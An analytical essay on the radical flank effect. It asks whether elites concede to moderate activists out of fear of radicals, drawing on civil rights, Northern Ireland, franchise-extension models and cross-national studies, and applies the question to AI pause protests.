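# Do Elites Reward Moderates to Head Off Radicals? The Threat Explanation of the Radical Flank Effect and AI Pause Protests

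## What is the radical flank effect?

The radical flank effect is the influence that the more extreme part of a social movement has on how well the moderates who share its cause do. Sociologists developed the idea by studying the American civil rights movement, and scholars have since looked for the effect in labour, feminist and anti-abortion campaigns. Militants may hurt the moderates by scaring off donors and giving the government an excuse to crack down on everyone, or they may help the moderates get more money and more of what they asked for.

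Scholars disagree about why radicals would help moderates. One explanation is that people in power make concessions to moderates because they fear something worse if they don't. Another is that moderates look better next to radicals. The difference matters for small movements such as the one now holding AI pause protests, where people demand that companies pause or stop developing the most capable AI systems. If the fear explanation is right, a protest that doesn't frighten people in power won't help the moderates who lobby on the same issue.

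### Radical in the eyes of whom?

The radical flank is the part of a movement whose demands or tactics outsiders see as more extreme than the rest, and the moderates are the groups outsiders find more acceptable. *Radical Flank Effects*, an encyclopedia entry by Herbert Haines, the sociologist who coined the term, defines radicalism by how legitimate outside audiences find a group's objectives, rhetoric and tactics. A group's label can therefore change over time. White Americans once saw the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and its lawsuits as radical, but by the late 1960s they saw the organization as moderate.

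A radical flank effect is positive when radicals' actions help moderates and negative when they hurt them. Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, list ways the harm can happen. Radicals may provoke repression that falls on all challengers, keep ordinary people away from the campaign, discredit everyone who opposes the government, or alienate third parties who might have helped. The gains come mostly from elites, the officials, legislators, company leaders, and large funders who have the power to grant a demand.

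Chenoweth and Schock find that the literature calls a group extreme for its methods, for how much change it wants, or for its rhetoric and unwillingness to compromise. A group can be extreme in one of these ways and moderate in another. The political scientist Jo Freeman (1975) called it a common mistake to arrange the two branches of the American women's liberation movement from left to right. Some groups labeled "reformist" had platforms that would have changed society beyond recognition, while groups labeled "radical" spent most of their effort on education.

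AI pause protests show the same mismatch between demands and tactics. Halting work at the frontier of a major industry is a sweeping demand, but a small lawful rally is about as mild as protest gets. An extreme demand doesn't harm the people in power until somebody can act on it, whereas a modest demand backed by a strike may harm them a great deal. So the threat explanation, in which elites reward moderates to head off radicals, depends mainly on what radicals can do. The contrast effect, in which radicals make moderates seem more reasonable without posing a threat, could come from words alone.

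The phrase also comes from Freeman, whose 1975 book described a "radical flank" of revolutionary women's groups that made other feminists look respectable. In Chenoweth and Schock's summary of her argument, lesbian and socialist feminists raised the bargaining power of the National Organization for Women (NOW), the largest feminist organisation, by pushing for more than the mainstream would attempt. Her article of the same year gives a small example that did not depend on anyone in power being afraid. After a national women's strike in August 1970, NOW's chapters often grew by 50 to 70 per cent. Freeman wrote that many of the newcomers chose NOW over the small women's liberation groups partly because it was easier to find and seemed more respectable.

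### Haines and the money

Freeman's evidence was a close study of one movement, whereas Haines tried to measure the effect in a 1984 article and a 1988 book. Haines argued in the book, *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, that the growth of Black radicalism helped the mainstream organisations, although many people believed that Black militants had set back the civil rights cause by provoking a white backlash.

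His main measure was outside income, which he called "exogenous income", meaning money from individuals, churches, labour unions, foundations, corporations, social and fraternal groups, and the government. As militancy grew, outsiders should have given less to moderates if radicals were hurting them, and more if radicals were helping them.

*An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, a critical review by the political scientist Mary Nell Morgan (1990), summarises Haines's test. Haines ranked seven organisations from most moderate to most radical: the National Urban League, the NAACP, the Legal Defense and Educational Fund (which began as the NAACP's legal arm), the Southern Regional Council, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). He gathered their outside income for each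 year from 1952 to 1970.

From 1957 the moderate groups' outside income generally rose, and during the 1960s the income of the movement as a whole rose sharply. After 1965 the income of the radical groups SNCC and CORE generally fell. Haines concluded that the radicals had increased the moderates' income.

The Urban League seems to account for much of the growth. *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of University of Wisconsin lecture slides, charts the groups' incomes with and without the Urban League. The scale runs to 16 million dollars with it and to 3.5 million for the other six groups. The group furthest from the militants therefore gained the most, which fits Haines's thesis, but much of the result depends on one organisation's accounts.

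Haines's data have serious gaps. He had to estimate or leave blank 46 per cent of the outside income figures, and SCLC and CORE would not give him their full accounts. The figures were better for the moderates, whose income he was trying to explain. Morgan also objects to the choice of organisations. Haines credits the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers, the groups that frightened white Americans most, with making moderates more acceptable, but neither is among the seven organisations he ranks, perhaps because nobody could get reliable figures for them.

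Another difficulty is that the moderates' income started climbing in 1957, years before "Black Power" became a slogan and before the large urban riots of the mid-1960s, so neither can have started the rise. This doesn't refute Haines, because he defines radicalism as relative, and the boycotters of the 1950s looked radical at the time. But it means that "the radicals" at the start of the period were different people doing different things from "the radicals" at the end. There is also no comparison movement with the same cause in the same decade but without militants to show how much donors would have given anyway.

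Chenoweth and Schock complain that research on flanks often confuses process goals, such as funding and attention, with the outcomes a movement exists to win. Haines also had evidence on legislation, though. In the middle of a racial crisis, Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the Voting Rights Act of 1965 and two major laws on poverty and schooling. These laws met old demands of the NAACP and the Urban League. Haines read this as officials choosing the moderate option when radicals had presented a harsher one. Morgan describes the legislative evidence as the lesser part of Haines's argument.

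### Fear or acceptance?

Even if the funding result is sound, it is consistent with two explanations. Funders may have feared escalation and given money to moderates to prevent it. Or the militants may have changed what counted as reasonable, so that people who had once found the NAACP alarming now saw it as safe to support.

Critics of the big foundations have long given the first explanation. An article in Black Agenda Report, a left-wing commentary site, quotes the writer Robert Allen as saying that the Ford Foundation hoped to channel the Black liberation movement "in an effort to forestall future urban rebellions". Marshall (2015), in *Black Liberation and the Foundations of Social Control*, argues more broadly that Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie paid for incremental reform to protect the wealthy interests on their boards. These are opponents' accounts of the foundations' motives, so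 they are weaker evidence than a trustee's own memo would be.

The Ford Foundation's spending can support either explanation. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, which holds the foundation's records, grants relating to African Americans rose from 2.5 per cent of its domestic programme spending in 1965 to 40 per cent in 1970. There were riots in those years, as the fear explanation requires. But new leaders also took over the foundation, and its programme staff pushed for more open support of racial justice, which looks more like a change in people's views or in who worked there.

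A 1986 study by J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert also has evidence for both sides. They combined newspaper reports of movement events with funding records. According to the summary in *Organizational Issues*, protest came before the outside money, so funders did not create the movement. The money went mainly to moderates, increasingly so after the mid-1960s, and it declined after 1973, once disruption had died down. We would expect this pattern if funders were paying for calm. But some money went to groups that funders knew were militant, apparently to support them rather than tame them, which is harder to explain if the funders were acting out of fear.

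Annual totals can't show whether moderates gain because elites fear the radicals or because moderates seem more acceptable by contrast, since militancy, publicity and sympathy all rose together. A better test would involve radicals who are extreme but harmless. If fear explains the effect, moderates should gain nothing in that case, but if acceptance explains it, they could still gain. Researchers have run experiments on contrast with audiences who were not under threat.

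### The threat explanation

According to the threat explanation, elites concede to moderates to prevent harm they expect from radicals or people who may join them. The disruption cost is what elites lose if the protest continues or escalates, and the concession cost is what they lose by granting the demand. Purely self-interested elites will concede when they expect the concession to prevent a larger loss than it causes.

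The threat explanation requires a credible threat, meaning that elites believe they are likely to suffer some harm if they refuse to concede. Without that belief, they have no harm to avoid by conceding, and the radicals give the moderates no leverage. Elites must also believe that conceding to the moderates will reduce the harm. This depends on the moderates' restraining power, which is their ability to keep supporters from joining or backing the radicals once a concession is made. If the radicals would carry on regardless, the threat gives elites no reason to concede.

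The threat explanation is narrower than the claim that radicals help moderates. Chenoweth and Schock list four routes by which a violent flank might help a nonviolent campaign, and only one of them, a political crisis that ends in the moderates' favour, resembles the threat explanation. In another, third parties fund and support the moderates as the more acceptable alternative. In a third, a spirit of opposition spreads from one group to the other, and in the fourth, armed groups protect peaceful ones from state violence. So evidence that a movement with a radical flank did well is not enough to show that anybody conceded out of fear.

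The threat also need not be violent. A strike, a boycott, lost votes or a refused permit can all be lawful and still hurt elites more than a concession would.

### Birmingham, 1963

Martin Luther King Jr. made the best-known statement of this logic in *Letter from a Birmingham Jail* (1963). He was responding to white clergymen who had called his campaign of marches and sit-ins against segregation "unwise and untimely". King described himself as standing between complacency in the Black community and a bitterness that came close to advocating violence, which found its largest expression in Elijah Muhammad's Muslim movement. He warned that if white Americans dismissed the nonviolent leaders as rabble-rousers, millions of Black people would "seek solace and security in black nationalist ideologies". He also wrote that frustration without a peaceful outlet would turn violent, and that "this is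 not a threat but a fact of history."

King's disclaimer is fair, because a person who threatens promises to do something himself, and King was describing what others would do against his wishes. For an official weighing the consequences of refusal, though, a warning and a threat are much the same. King also wrote that without the philosophy of nonviolence, many Southern streets would already be "flowing with blood". The letter is evidence of how a moderate pressed the argument to clergymen, but it doesn't establish that anyone in power gave way to avoid violence.

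King was the moderate here because he was reasonable to deal with compared with Elijah Muhammad. Haines ranked King's organization, the SCLC, fifth of seven from moderate to radical, and the clergymen thought King extreme.

The letter also gives an example of peaceful pressure and how it can fail. In September 1962, Birmingham's merchants promised, among other things, to remove the humiliating racial signs from their stores. In return, the local movement's leaders called off all demonstrations. The merchants' promise was a preemptive concession, meaning one made to avoid a feared harm before it arrives. A few signs came down briefly and then went back up, and the rest were never removed. Once the demonstrations were off, the merchants had less reason to keep their word. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which it is hard to make a promise believable because the person making it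 will later have reason to break it.

King and his colleagues planned their campaign for the Easter season, the biggest shopping period after Christmas, because they expected a boycott to follow and wanted it to cost merchants sales. Anything the merchants granted after losing those sales would be a reactive concession, one made after the protest had already done damage. Reactive concessions are easy to identify for one city's shops but harder elsewhere. A foundation that gave money in the autumn after a summer of riots was reacting to those riots, but it may also have been trying to prevent more the next summer.

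### The argument reaches AI

A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, describes the threat explanation in terms of what each side can expect if there is no deal. Officials lose nothing by ignoring a movement that takes care never to upset anyone, because it will go on not upsetting anyone. But when a harsher movement is recruiting from the mild one, every refusal sends it new members, and compromise starts to look better than refusing. For this reason, the commenter doesn't want the activists of PauseAI, a group that organises pause protests, to disappear, despite thinking that the group is mistaken and that its success would push researchers towards more efficient algorithms. The commenter cites Gandhi and King, and believes that every successful nonviolent push for major change in governance had a fringe that it disowned.

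The historical argument is weak because most large movements have a radical fringe, including those that fail. Chenoweth and Schock cite William Gamson's study of 53 randomly selected American challenges between 1800 and 1945, in which the presence of more militant organisations did not improve the chances of less militant ones with the same interests. Their own study covers 106 mass nonviolent campaigns to topple a government or win independence. They found no benefit from a simultaneous armed struggle, which was associated with lower popular participation, and lower participation was associated with less success. Those campaigns are very different from campaigns for AI regulation, but they are the kind the commenter has in mind when invoking Gandhi.

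Another forum member pointed out that King had embraced "direct action", including marches that blocked streets and sit-ins that blocked businesses. The commenter accepted the correction and edited the post to separate violent or destructive action from peaceful obstruction. The argument works just as well without violence, since it only requires that disappointed supporters have an option more damaging to elites, such as a strike, a consumer boycott or voting as a bloc. If AI companies and legislators see no such option, then by the commenter's own reasoning they can ignore both the protesters and the moderates.

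## When does conceding to moderates pay?

Elites who face a movement with a radical flank can ignore it, concede something to the moderates, or try to suppress the protest. The simple arithmetic rule below illustrates how to compare these options, using invented numbers in arbitrary units. Few officials would calculate so exactly.

### The elite's choice

Let L be the loss that elites would suffer if the conflict escalated, such as the cost of a long strike or the seats a party would lose at the next election. Let p0 be the chance of escalation if elites ignore the moderates, and p1 the chance after they concede. C is the concession cost, which elites pay whether or not the escalation comes. On average, ignoring the moderates costs p0 × L, while conceding costs C + p1 × L. Conceding is therefore cheaper than ignoring them when

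C < (p0 − p1) × L

Suppose that L, the loss to elites from escalation, is 100, and that conceding to the moderates loses them 15 but cuts the chance of escalation from 30 per cent to 10 per cent. Their expected loss is 30 if they ignore the moderates and 25 if they concede (15 from the concession plus 10 from the remaining risk of escalation), so they should concede.

Now suppose that the moderates have little restraining power, and a concession would only lower the chance of escalation to 28 per cent. Elites would give up 15 to reduce their expected loss by 2, so they should refuse, even though the radicals are just as dangerous as before. They should also refuse if the moderates can restrain their supporters but the radicals are nearly harmless. If L is 1 instead of 100, elites would give up 15 to reduce their expected loss by 0.2. Even if the radicals were certain to escalate, elites would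 lose only 1 by refusing.

Elites may also be able to repress the movement through bans, arrests or lawsuits. If they lose 10 by repressing it and still face a 25 per cent chance of escalation, their expected loss is 35, which is worse than conceding or doing nothing. But if they lose only 5 and the chance falls to 10 per cent, their expected loss is 15, and elites who would otherwise have conceded should repress the movement instead.

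| Situation | Ignore | Concede | Repress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderates can restrain supporters, repression is costly | 30 | 25 | 35 |
| Moderates can't restrain supporters | 30 | 43 | 35 |
| Radicals are nearly harmless | 0.3 | 15.1 | 10.25 |
| Repression is cheap and works | 30 | 25 | 15 |

Conceding to moderates pays when the feared loss (L) is large and fairly likely, the moderates can make it less likely, granting the demand costs little, and repression costs a lot or doesn't work. In the first row of the table, elites would pay up to 20 for the concession. If it costs 15, L has to be above 75, and the moderates have to at least halve the risk. Whether AI pause protests meet these conditions depends on what companies and officials stand to lose from the protests.

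Under the rule, moderates' leverage depends on how much a concession would reduce the danger, so more frightening radicals don't always increase it. If the radicals grew so strong that the chance of escalation was 60 per cent without a concession and 55 per cent with one, conceding would lower the chance by only 5 percentage points, and elites should refuse. The moderates would have lost their leverage even though the movement had become twice as dangerous.

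Elites also have to estimate these chances, and they may be wrong. Moderates have an incentive to exaggerate both the danger from the radicals and their own ability to calm things down. Elites know this and may discount what moderates tell them, so a record of calling off protests and keeping them off is probably more convincing than a warning.

### Cheap concessions and precedents

When elites concede, other groups may see that pressure worked and try it themselves, or the same group may come back for more. This adds a precedent cost to the cost of the concession itself. If elites expect a precedent cost of 10 in the first example, the full cost of conceding rises from 15 to 25. That is more than the 20 they would save, so they should refuse.

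The risk that a concession will encourage other groups to use the same tactic depends on how many could copy it and whether they believe pressure produced the concession. Elites therefore have a reason to negotiate with moderates instead of radicals, because an agreement with a respectable group gives other militants less encouragement. They also have a reason to say that the moderates' arguments persuaded them. This makes the threat explanation harder to test, because officials who gave in out of fear have a reason not to admit it.

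Elites might try to keep costs down with a small concession, but this may satisfy few of the movement's supporters. If a small concession costs 5 and lowers the chance of escalation from 30 to 27 per cent, it saves only 3, so it's a worse deal than the larger concession that costs 15 and saves 20.

### Luders's two costs

In *The Logic of Social Movement Outcomes*, the opening chapter of a book on the American civil rights movement, Joseph Luders (2010) asked why the targets of social movements give in to demands. His explanation starts from the target's disruption costs and concession costs. Researchers had mostly studied the protesters, for example whether they used violence, and Luders wanted them to look more at the targets.

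He sorts targets into four types, depending on whether each cost is low or high:

- **Conformers** face low disruption costs and low concession costs. They follow local custom, whatever it is.
- **Resisters** face low disruption costs and high concession costs. They oppose the movement firmly.
- **Accommodators** face high disruption costs and low concession costs. They concede.
- **Vacillators** face high costs of both kinds. They switch between token concessions, negotiation and repression.

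The same protest can put two targets in different categories. In the book's *Conclusion*, Luders writes that the measure of damage depends on the target. A shop owner may look at lost sales and a mayor at lost votes, so a boycott that ruins the shop may hardly bother the mayor. In *Local Struggles*, a chapter of case studies, he adds that targets consider how third parties will react, since conceding may anger neighbours or customers.

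This helps to explain how the civil rights movement won concessions in places where most white people opposed it. In *The Calculus of Compromise*, another chapter of the book, Luders argues that most white southerners preferred segregation, but relatively few gained much from segregated restaurants and schools or from keeping Black people from voting, so most had little to lose by giving way. In most places, the organised opposition was weaker than public opinion suggested, and the fiercest resistance came from interests that had a lot to lose from the demands and little to lose from the protests. *Dynamics of political protests*, a cross-national study of protests from 1990 to 2014, found a similar pattern among governments, which tended to use coercion when they had a lot to lose from conceding and to accommodate protesters when they had a lot to lose from disruption.

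Luders's four types compare the cost of disruption with the cost of conceding, whereas the decision rule compares the cost of conceding with the disruption that a concession would prevent. A target that faces enormous disruption and a demand that would cost little to meet is an accommodator in Luders's scheme, but it may have no reason to concede if the disruption would continue anyway. This matters more when a movement has a radical flank, because the people who receive the concession aren't the ones causing most of the fear.

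### Northern Ireland, 1968

In *Vacillators or Resisters?*, Erin-Beth Turner and Gianluca De Fazio applied Luders's framework to cabinet papers from Northern Ireland. In 1968, a civil rights movement was demanding an end to discrimination in jobs and public housing, which mainly hurt the Catholic minority. It also wanted every adult to have a vote in local elections, where only ratepayers could vote and companies had votes too. Northern Ireland's government, based at Stormont, was unionist, meaning that it wanted Northern Ireland to remain in the United Kingdom, and it depended on loyalist voters, many of whom opposed the movement.

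On 5 October, police baton-charged a banned civil rights march in Derry while an Irish television crew filmed, and two days of rioting followed. Four days after the march, students in Belfast formed People's Democracy, which became the movement's radical flank. Most of the pressure on the Northern Ireland government then came through London. The British prime minister, Harold Wilson, threatened to cut off Northern Ireland's funding and later warned that his government would impose universal suffrage if Stormont refused it. On 20 November, the police told the Northern Ireland cabinet that they couldn't enforce a ban on marches in Derry, and that disorder could get completely out of control unless politicians found a way to calm things.

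The disruption costs were therefore high, and ministers feared both violence in the streets and losing power. But the concession costs were high too, because universal suffrage would anger loyalists and give the vote to more Catholics, many of whom were hostile to the government. Reforming public housing would also lose loyalist votes, but ministers saw it as much less explosive. For this reason, Luders recommends estimating the costs of each demand separately.

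On 22 November, Terence O'Neill, the prime minister of Northern Ireland, announced a Five-Point Plan. It included fairer housing allocation, an ombudsman to hear complaints, a review of the government's emergency powers, and the end of the company vote. It did not include universal suffrage. The government had also banned most marches in Derry that month. Turner and De Fazio conclude that O'Neill and most of his cabinet were vacillators, who mixed repression with limited reform as Luders's framework predicts.

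The plan divided the movement. Moderate groups such as the Northern Ireland Civil Rights Association called a truce, while People's Democracy planned another march, which helped to radicalise the conflict. So the moderates accepted the concession but couldn't restrain the radicals. The government's chief whip had warned the cabinet that the agitation would continue if the plan left out the franchise. By leaving it out, ministers made the plan easier for themselves but probably less effective at keeping people off the streets.

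The cabinet papers also show that most ministers thought it would be unwise to make radical changes under what they called "duress". They may have worried that giving in would set a precedent and encourage further demands, that it would make them look weak to loyalist voters, or both. Either concern would have made them more reluctant to concede, regardless of whether universal suffrage was a good idea.

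William Craig, the minister of home affairs, doesn't fit the framework as well. He faced the same high costs as his colleagues, but he consistently resisted the movement, lost his job over it and kept opposing it for the rest of his life. Turner and De Fazio argue that Luders leaves out ideology and emotion, which can make conceding painful for reasons other than votes or money. They acknowledge that Craig may have been acting strategically, since his hard line later made him a leading figure in loyalist politics.

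We could include Craig's convictions in his concession cost, but if we infer that his convictions were strong from his refusal to concede, the rule could explain any refusal and would predict nothing. We would need separate evidence of what he believed, such as his letters or what he said before the protests began.

### Why a promise may not be enough

In the decision rule, a concession either happens or doesn't. In reality, elites may go back on it, as Birmingham's merchants did with their segregation signs. If the movement's supporters expect this, the concession won't calm them, and p1 will stay close to p0. The commitment problem can therefore stop a deal that would have left both sides better off.

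Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, used this problem to explain why the rich in nineteenth-century Europe, who controlled the state, gave poorer people the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the rich knew poorer people would use the vote to tax them, but extended it because they were afraid of revolution. They quote Earl Grey, the British prime minister, who said in 1831 that the principle of his electoral reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

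Fear alone doesn't explain why the rich gave up power, since they could have paid the poor to stay calm. Acemoglu and Robinson built a mathematical model to show when payments would fail. It has a rich elite and a poor majority, and in each period the following things happen:

1. Everyone learns whether the poor are in a position to revolt. This happens with probability q, and in other periods a revolution would gain them nothing.
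2. The elite decides whether to extend the vote. If it doesn't, it chooses how much to tax everyone's income and share out equally.
3. The poor decide whether to revolt. If they have the vote and don't revolt, they set the tax themselves.

In the model, a revolution always succeeds, destroys some of the economy's wealth and leaves the elite with nothing, so the elite will do whatever it can to prevent one. But it can offer only so much, because people move into untaxed work at home if taxes get too high. When the poor can't revolt, the elite has no reason to pay them anything.

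Suppose that four-fifths of the people are poor and earn 1 each per period, that average income across the whole population is 4, and that the highest workable tax rate is 50 per cent. At that rate, a poor person keeps 0.5 and receives 2 from the shared tax revenue, for a total of 2.5. A revolution would destroy 60 per cent of the economy and leave each poor person with 2 per period from then on. The poor would prefer permanent redistribution to a revolution, but they would prefer a revolution to continuing to earn 1.

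If the elite keeps power, the poor receive 2.5 in periods when they could revolt and 1 in all others. Suppose they could revolt in a share q of periods, and they value income in the next period at nine-tenths of income now. In a period when they could revolt, the elite's best offer is then worth an average of 2.5 − 1.35 × (1 − q) per period, compared with 2 from a revolution. If they can revolt in one period out of five, the offer is worth 1.42, so they will revolt unless the elite gives them the vote. The vote guarantees them 2.5 because they are the majority and set the tax. If they can revolt in four periods out of five, the offer is worth 2.23, and they accept the payments. They accept once q is above about 0.63.

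So a temporary threat can lead to lasting reform, while a permanent one can lead only to repeated payments. When the poor know their strength is temporary, they want protection that will outlast it, but if they expect to remain strong, they can trust the elite to keep paying out of fear. The elite prefers payments when they are enough, because it then pays only when it has to.

Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain a difference between Germany and its neighbours. Germany had the largest socialist party in Europe and a strong labour movement, but its rulers created a welfare state rather than give workers political power. Britain and France, where workers were less organised, extended the vote. German men over 25 could vote in national elections after 1870, but landlords controlled voting in the countryside and parliament couldn't appoint ministers. In the model, a vote solves the commitment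 problem only if it gives people control over what the government does.

The result doesn't depend much on the model's simplifying assumption that both sides ignore the past. Acemoglu and Robinson show in an appendix that if the poor can punish the elite for breaking earlier promises, payments are enough in more cases. But if the poor can revolt only rarely, the elite still has to extend the vote.

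Few movements ask for control of the state, but the same reasoning applies to smaller concessions. A company can drop a voluntary promise more easily than a legislature can repeal a law. Acemoglu and Robinson mention that governments find social security harder to cut than other kinds of redistribution, and that constitutions and international institutions can also bind future governments. Elites give up more when they make a concession they can't easily take back, but it should also do more to calm the people they're worried about.

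### What the model leaves out

This model is hard to apply to the radical flank effect mainly because it has no moderates or radicals. Acemoglu and Robinson treat the poor as a single player, so the people who receive the concession are the same people who might have revolted, and a good enough offer removes the threat. In a divided movement, the elite makes a deal with the moderates while the radicals decide whether to carry on, and the model doesn't cover whether the moderates could stop them. The elite also can't repress anyone in the model, so it never has to weigh the cost of a concession against the cost of police and prisons.

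The British reform of 1832 shows why it matters that Acemoglu and Robinson's model has no middle class. The reform gave the vote mainly to the middle classes and left out most workers. The electorate rose to 813,000, while about 23 million people still couldn't vote. Acemoglu and Robinson note that in their model, extending the vote to only part of the population wouldn't be useful unless it made the poor a majority of voters, because the elite could otherwise stop redistributing whenever it liked. They suggest adding a middle class to allow for gradual reforms.

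The 1832 reform makes more sense if the elite wanted to win over the more acceptable part of the opposition. The middle classes gained something lasting, and workers lost potential allies. Working-class agitation continued in the Chartist movement of the 1830s and 1840s, but Parliament didn't extend the vote again until 1867. This account is closer to the threat explanation of the radical flank effect than to Acemoglu and Robinson's formal model, although we can't tell from the reform alone how much of the calm that followed came from dividing the opposition.

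The economist Luis Angeles (2008), in *Democratization as a cost-saving device*, raised two other objections. One is that European workers' power grew fairly steadily, whereas in Acemoglu and Robinson's model it rises and falls at random. The average vote for left-wing parties rose from 4.7 per cent in the early 1880s to 33 per cent in the 1940s. If workers could expect to stay strong, the elite's promises should have been credible without extending the vote, and their explanation for reform would no longer work.

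His other objection is that workers have to organise marches and strikes to threaten the elite, and they lose wages while they take part. In Angeles's model, the poor's strength never changes, but they have to spend resources on each threat. If they accept a temporary concession, they have to threaten the elite again in every later period. They want the vote so that they don't have to keep making threats.

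In his model, the poor compare the cost of one revolution with the cost of endless threats. If they value next period's income at nine-tenths of this period's, all future threats cost as much as nine threats today. So if a revolution costs less than nine times as much as a threat, no temporary concession, however generous, will satisfy them, and the elite has to offer democracy. If a revolution costs more, a temporary concession can be enough.

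Angeles's point about costs also applies to radical flanks. Supporters get tired, run out of money or go back to work, so elites may decide to wait instead of conceding. An official who believes the protests will fade by autumn has a low p0, however disruptive they are in June. A movement that can keep protesting for years without exhausting its supporters may be more persuasive than one that can cause a major disruption only once.

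Moderates also have a commitment problem, because elites need to believe that moderates will keep restraining their supporters after winning the concession. A law that elites can't easily repeal gives supporters more reason to trust the deal, but leaves elites with less to withhold if protests resume. One way around this is to make the exchange in stages. In Birmingham, the movement's leaders could have suspended demonstrations for a few weeks at a time, agreeing to each new pause only if the segregation signs were still down.

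## Have governments conceded to moderates to avoid something worse?

The Northern Ireland cabinet papers show ministers weighing reform against disorder, but we can't tell from one case how often governments give way to moderates out of fear. Several researchers have compared large numbers of campaigns or countries, but only a few separate a movement's moderates from its radicals. The others ask whether fear of revolution makes governments more likely to reform at all. If it didn't, the threat explanation would be much weaker, but governments could reform out of fear without favouring moderates.

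### Peaceful campaigns with a violent fringe

The most direct test is *Better the Devil You Know?* (Belgioioso, Costalli and Gleditsch, 2019), which studies fringe terrorism, meaning attacks by groups that share a mainly nonviolent campaign's political goals. Governments rarely make concessions to terrorists because that would set a dangerous precedent, but they may offer something to the peaceful part of the movement to keep its supporters from drifting towards the violent part. Belgioioso and colleagues expect this only where the moderates have a hierarchical organisation whose central leadership can negotiate for the movement and keep its supporters in line. In the decision rule, the attacks raise the chance of escalation if the government refuses (p0), and a strong organisation lowers the chance of escalation after a concession (p1).

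They used a database of 109 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1946 and 2006, each with at least 1,000 participants and an ambitious goal, such as changing the regime or winning independence. They treated each year of a campaign as a separate observation, which gave them 307 campaign-years. They counted terrorism as systematic if groups with the campaign's goals carried out at least three attacks in a year, and they checked that the attacks came before any concessions that year. They counted a campaign as making substantial gains if the government went beyond conciliatory words, for example by opening negotiations, changing a policy or removing a leader, or if the campaign won everything it wanted.

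Campaigns made substantial gains in 46 per cent of the years with systematic terrorism (43 of 93) and 36 per cent of the years without it (77 of 211). If every campaign-year were independent, a gap this wide would occur by chance about one time in nine. Many of the years come from the same campaigns, so the evidence is weaker than that. Central leadership by itself made even less difference, with substantial gains in 40 per cent of years for campaigns that had it and 37 per cent for those that didn't.

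Terrorism seems to matter much more in campaigns with central leadership. Belgioioso and colleagues used a statistical model that accounts for the campaign's size and length, government repression, national income and other differences. In campaigns without central leadership, terrorism made almost no difference to the chance of substantial gains (a coefficient of 0.087, with a standard error of 0.231). In campaigns with central leadership, the coefficient was higher by 1.706, about three times the standard error of 0.554 for that increase.

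To express these coefficients as percentages, suppose a campaign has a 30 per cent chance of substantial gains in a year without terrorism. In a year with terrorism, its estimated chance would be about 33 per cent if it had no central leadership and about 90 per cent if it did.

We should be suspicious of such a large jump because it rests on few cases. If centrally led campaigns were as likely as others to have a terrorist fringe, only about 29 campaign-years would have both central leadership and a terrorist fringe, and some of those would be successive years of one campaign. The model also leaves out 71 of the 307 campaign-years. The result held up when Belgioioso and colleagues counted only complete victories and when they added campaigns against colonial rule, but these checks reuse many of the same cases.

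They did not find the same pattern with riots as with terrorism. If anything, riots were associated with fewer gains for centrally led campaigns, although the estimate is too uncertain to mean much (−0.611, with a standard error of 0.423). They explain the difference by how organised the violence is. Riots often break out in anger at the police, whereas a terrorist group plans its attacks and may hope to grow into an army, so governments have more reason to see terrorism as an early sign of war.

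A broader measure, which counts radical flanks that use any kind of violence, showed no clear benefit either (0.396, with a standard error of 0.470). This is harder to explain, because the measure includes guerrilla warfare, which takes more organisation than terrorism and ought to frighten a government at least as much. Perhaps a government already fighting guerrillas has less escalation left to prevent, but Belgioioso and colleagues didn't test that. Chenoweth and Schock also found no overall benefit from armed flanks.

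Governments that are losing control may attract more attacks and make more concessions, even if the attacks don't influence the concessions. Belgioioso and colleagues can show whether attacks or concessions came first within a year, but not whether something else caused both.

Most of these campaigns took place under undemocratic governments, and many wanted to replace the government or break away from the state. Rulers would lose a great deal by granting such demands, so only a very serious threat would make conceding worthwhile. A smaller demand might succeed with much less pressure. The results therefore don't imply that governments respond only to violence, and they are weak evidence of how a democracy would treat a lawful movement asking for a regulation.

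Belgioioso and colleagues expect violence to harm peaceful movements by driving away supporters, and perhaps by stopping strong moderate organisations from forming. They found no case in their data of a mainstream nonviolent organisation directing the attacks or colluding in them.

### Thailand, Albania and Sri Lanka

Belgioioso and colleagues also describe three campaigns to show how the process might work. They chose Thailand and Albania because the process should be visible there if it exists anywhere, so these two cases illustrate the theory but do little to test it.

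In Thailand, the publisher Sondhi Limthongkul began holding rallies in 2005 to demand the resignation of the prime minister, Thaksin Shinawatra. The government had taken Sondhi's television talk show off the air after he used it to denounce corruption. In January 2006, attackers targeted Thaksin and the Ministry of Justice, while Sondhi repeatedly called for peaceful protest. In February, a new coalition called the People's Alliance for Democracy brought together unions, human rights activists and others who wanted Thaksin out. On 24 February, Thaksin called new elections. He said that intelligence reports of "ill-intentioned people" joining the protests to start violence had influenced his decision.

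The speech is weak evidence that Thaksin was making a preemptive concession, though it sounds like one. A leader under pressure would rather be seen saving the country from troublemakers than giving in to protesters. The alliance also included factions of the Thai military, which could have frightened Thaksin whether or not anyone attacked a ministry. And the protesters wanted him to leave office, but an election gave him a chance to keep it.

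Albania's communist leader, Ramiz Alia, faced mass demonstrations in the second half of 1990, after other communist governments in Europe had fallen. That November, crowds killed police officers and attacked public buildings, and Alia warned of anarchy. In December, moderates founded the Democratic Party with the communist leadership's tacit consent. One of the party's leaders denounced "hooligans and provocateurs" and promised continued dialogue. Alia met the party's leaders, dismissed five members of the politburo, the communists' ruling committee, and promised multiparty elections. The communists later governed in coalition with the opposition.

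Here the concessions clearly went to the moderates, who negotiated with Alia and got a legal party, an election and eventually a share in government. But the November violence looks more like rioting than planned terrorism, and Belgioioso and colleagues found no statistical benefit from riots. The Democratic Party was also new, so Alia had little reason to think it could restrain anyone. He may have been more influenced by what had happened to neighbouring governments.

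Sri Lanka shows what can happen when moderates are weak. In the early 1970s, the Sinhalese-dominated government shut the main Tamil parties out of power. Tamil groups formed the Tamil United Front in 1972, but it never became the accepted voice of the Tamil population and failed to isolate the militants. By the late 1970s, the militant Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam were taking over as the leading Tamil organisation. The conflict became a civil war, which the government won in 2009.

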